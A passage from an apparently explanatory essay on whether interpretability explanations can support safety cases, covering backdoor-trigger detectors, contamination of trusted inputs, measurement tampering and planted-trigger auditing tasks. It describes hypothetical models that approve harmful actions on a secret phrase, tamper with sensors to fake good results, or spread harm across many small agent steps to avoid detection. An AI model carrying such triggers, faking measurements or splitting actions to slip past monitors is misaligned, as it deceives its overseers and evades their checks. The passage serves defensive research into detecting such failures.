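These results are encouraging for the fourth premise, since a detector can respond to a trigger that no test contained. They give much less support to the claim that a model has no hidden mechanism. All the successes involve flaws that researchers planted, which may be unusually separate from the rest of the model. A detector also does nothing until the trigger appears, so it helps only if the developer can stop the action in time. This is easy when the action is deleting a file, but hard when an agent takes hundreds of small steps, none of which looks harmful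 alone.

The trusted inputs are another weak point. If one request in the company's logs contained the secret phrase and nobody noticed, the detector could take the trigger's activation from that request and reproduce the approval. A larger trusted set reduces false alarms but makes such contamination more likely.

### Trying to use the explanation

A third option, which Shlegeris recommended, is to judge an explanation by what people can do with it. In a later review posted under Redwood Research's original article, he extended this advice to all research that uses models' internals. The tasks he suggested included detecting measurement tampering, where a model makes the sensors show a good result without achieving one, and getting a strong model to generalise well from a weaker supervisor's labels.

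For the file classifier, a good task would be to write requests for which the researcher's explanation and its rivals predict different outputs. If the network checks ownership, it should refuse a deletion by someone who last edited a file but doesn't own it. The researcher should write down the prediction before running the network, because it is easy to explain almost any result afterwards. A correct prediction would support the third premise by ruling out one way it could fail.

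A harder task would be to tell mechanisms apart. Someone else could train a second classifier that checks for the last editor and makes the same decisions on all the logged requests. The researcher would then receive the two networks without labels and use the explanation to identify each from its weights and activations, without sending either any new requests. The chance of getting ten such pairs right by guessing would be about one in a thousand.

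The work on rearrangements by Wu, Jaburi and colleagues comes close to this. All 100 networks were essentially perfect on every possible input, so no test of their answers could have separated them. The proofs separated them into two groups, and many of the networks in the second group turned out to have visibly different weights. The explanation was therefore useful partly because it failed on those networks.

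Stephen Casper's public interpretability puzzles involved working out the hidden rule behind a network's training labels. A commenter on Redwood Research's article points out that two researchers used tests like causal scrubbing to confirm their solutions. Puzzles like these are good evidence because the person who set them knows the answer, so the resampling score can be compared with it.

Researchers have used explanations of language models to find failures, as with the repeated names and the very long lists. Those successes help most with inferring how a model behaves on untested inputs. They also help with rare behaviour if the explanation suggests where to look, but a search that finds nothing is weak evidence unless the same people can find deliberately planted failures.

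Tools that developers already use can also do poorly on practical tasks. In 2026, Anthropic tested whether its interpretability tools helped an AI agent work out which feature of a prompt was causing a behaviour. The results were negative. The tools' output nearly always described both the feature and the behaviour, but both were usually visible in the transcript. The output almost never linked the two causally, so the agent had to infer the link from thousands of tokens of indirect clues.

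Anthropic notes that it established the right answers by running the model on altered prompts, so anyone able to run the model could have found them without the tools. Most practical tasks that are easy to score have the same problem. If researchers can check the answer by running the model, running the model is usually also the best way to find it, so the task won't show whether an explanation adds anything.

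The most informative task for the file classifier would therefore be one where extra runs help little. A separate team could plant a secret phrase in some copies of the network. One group of investigators would get the explanation and access to the activations, while another could only send requests. If the first group identified the altered copies far more reliably, the company would have evidence that its explanation helps people find triggers that the logs don't contain. The company would still have to argue that a trigger nobody planted would be as easy to find.
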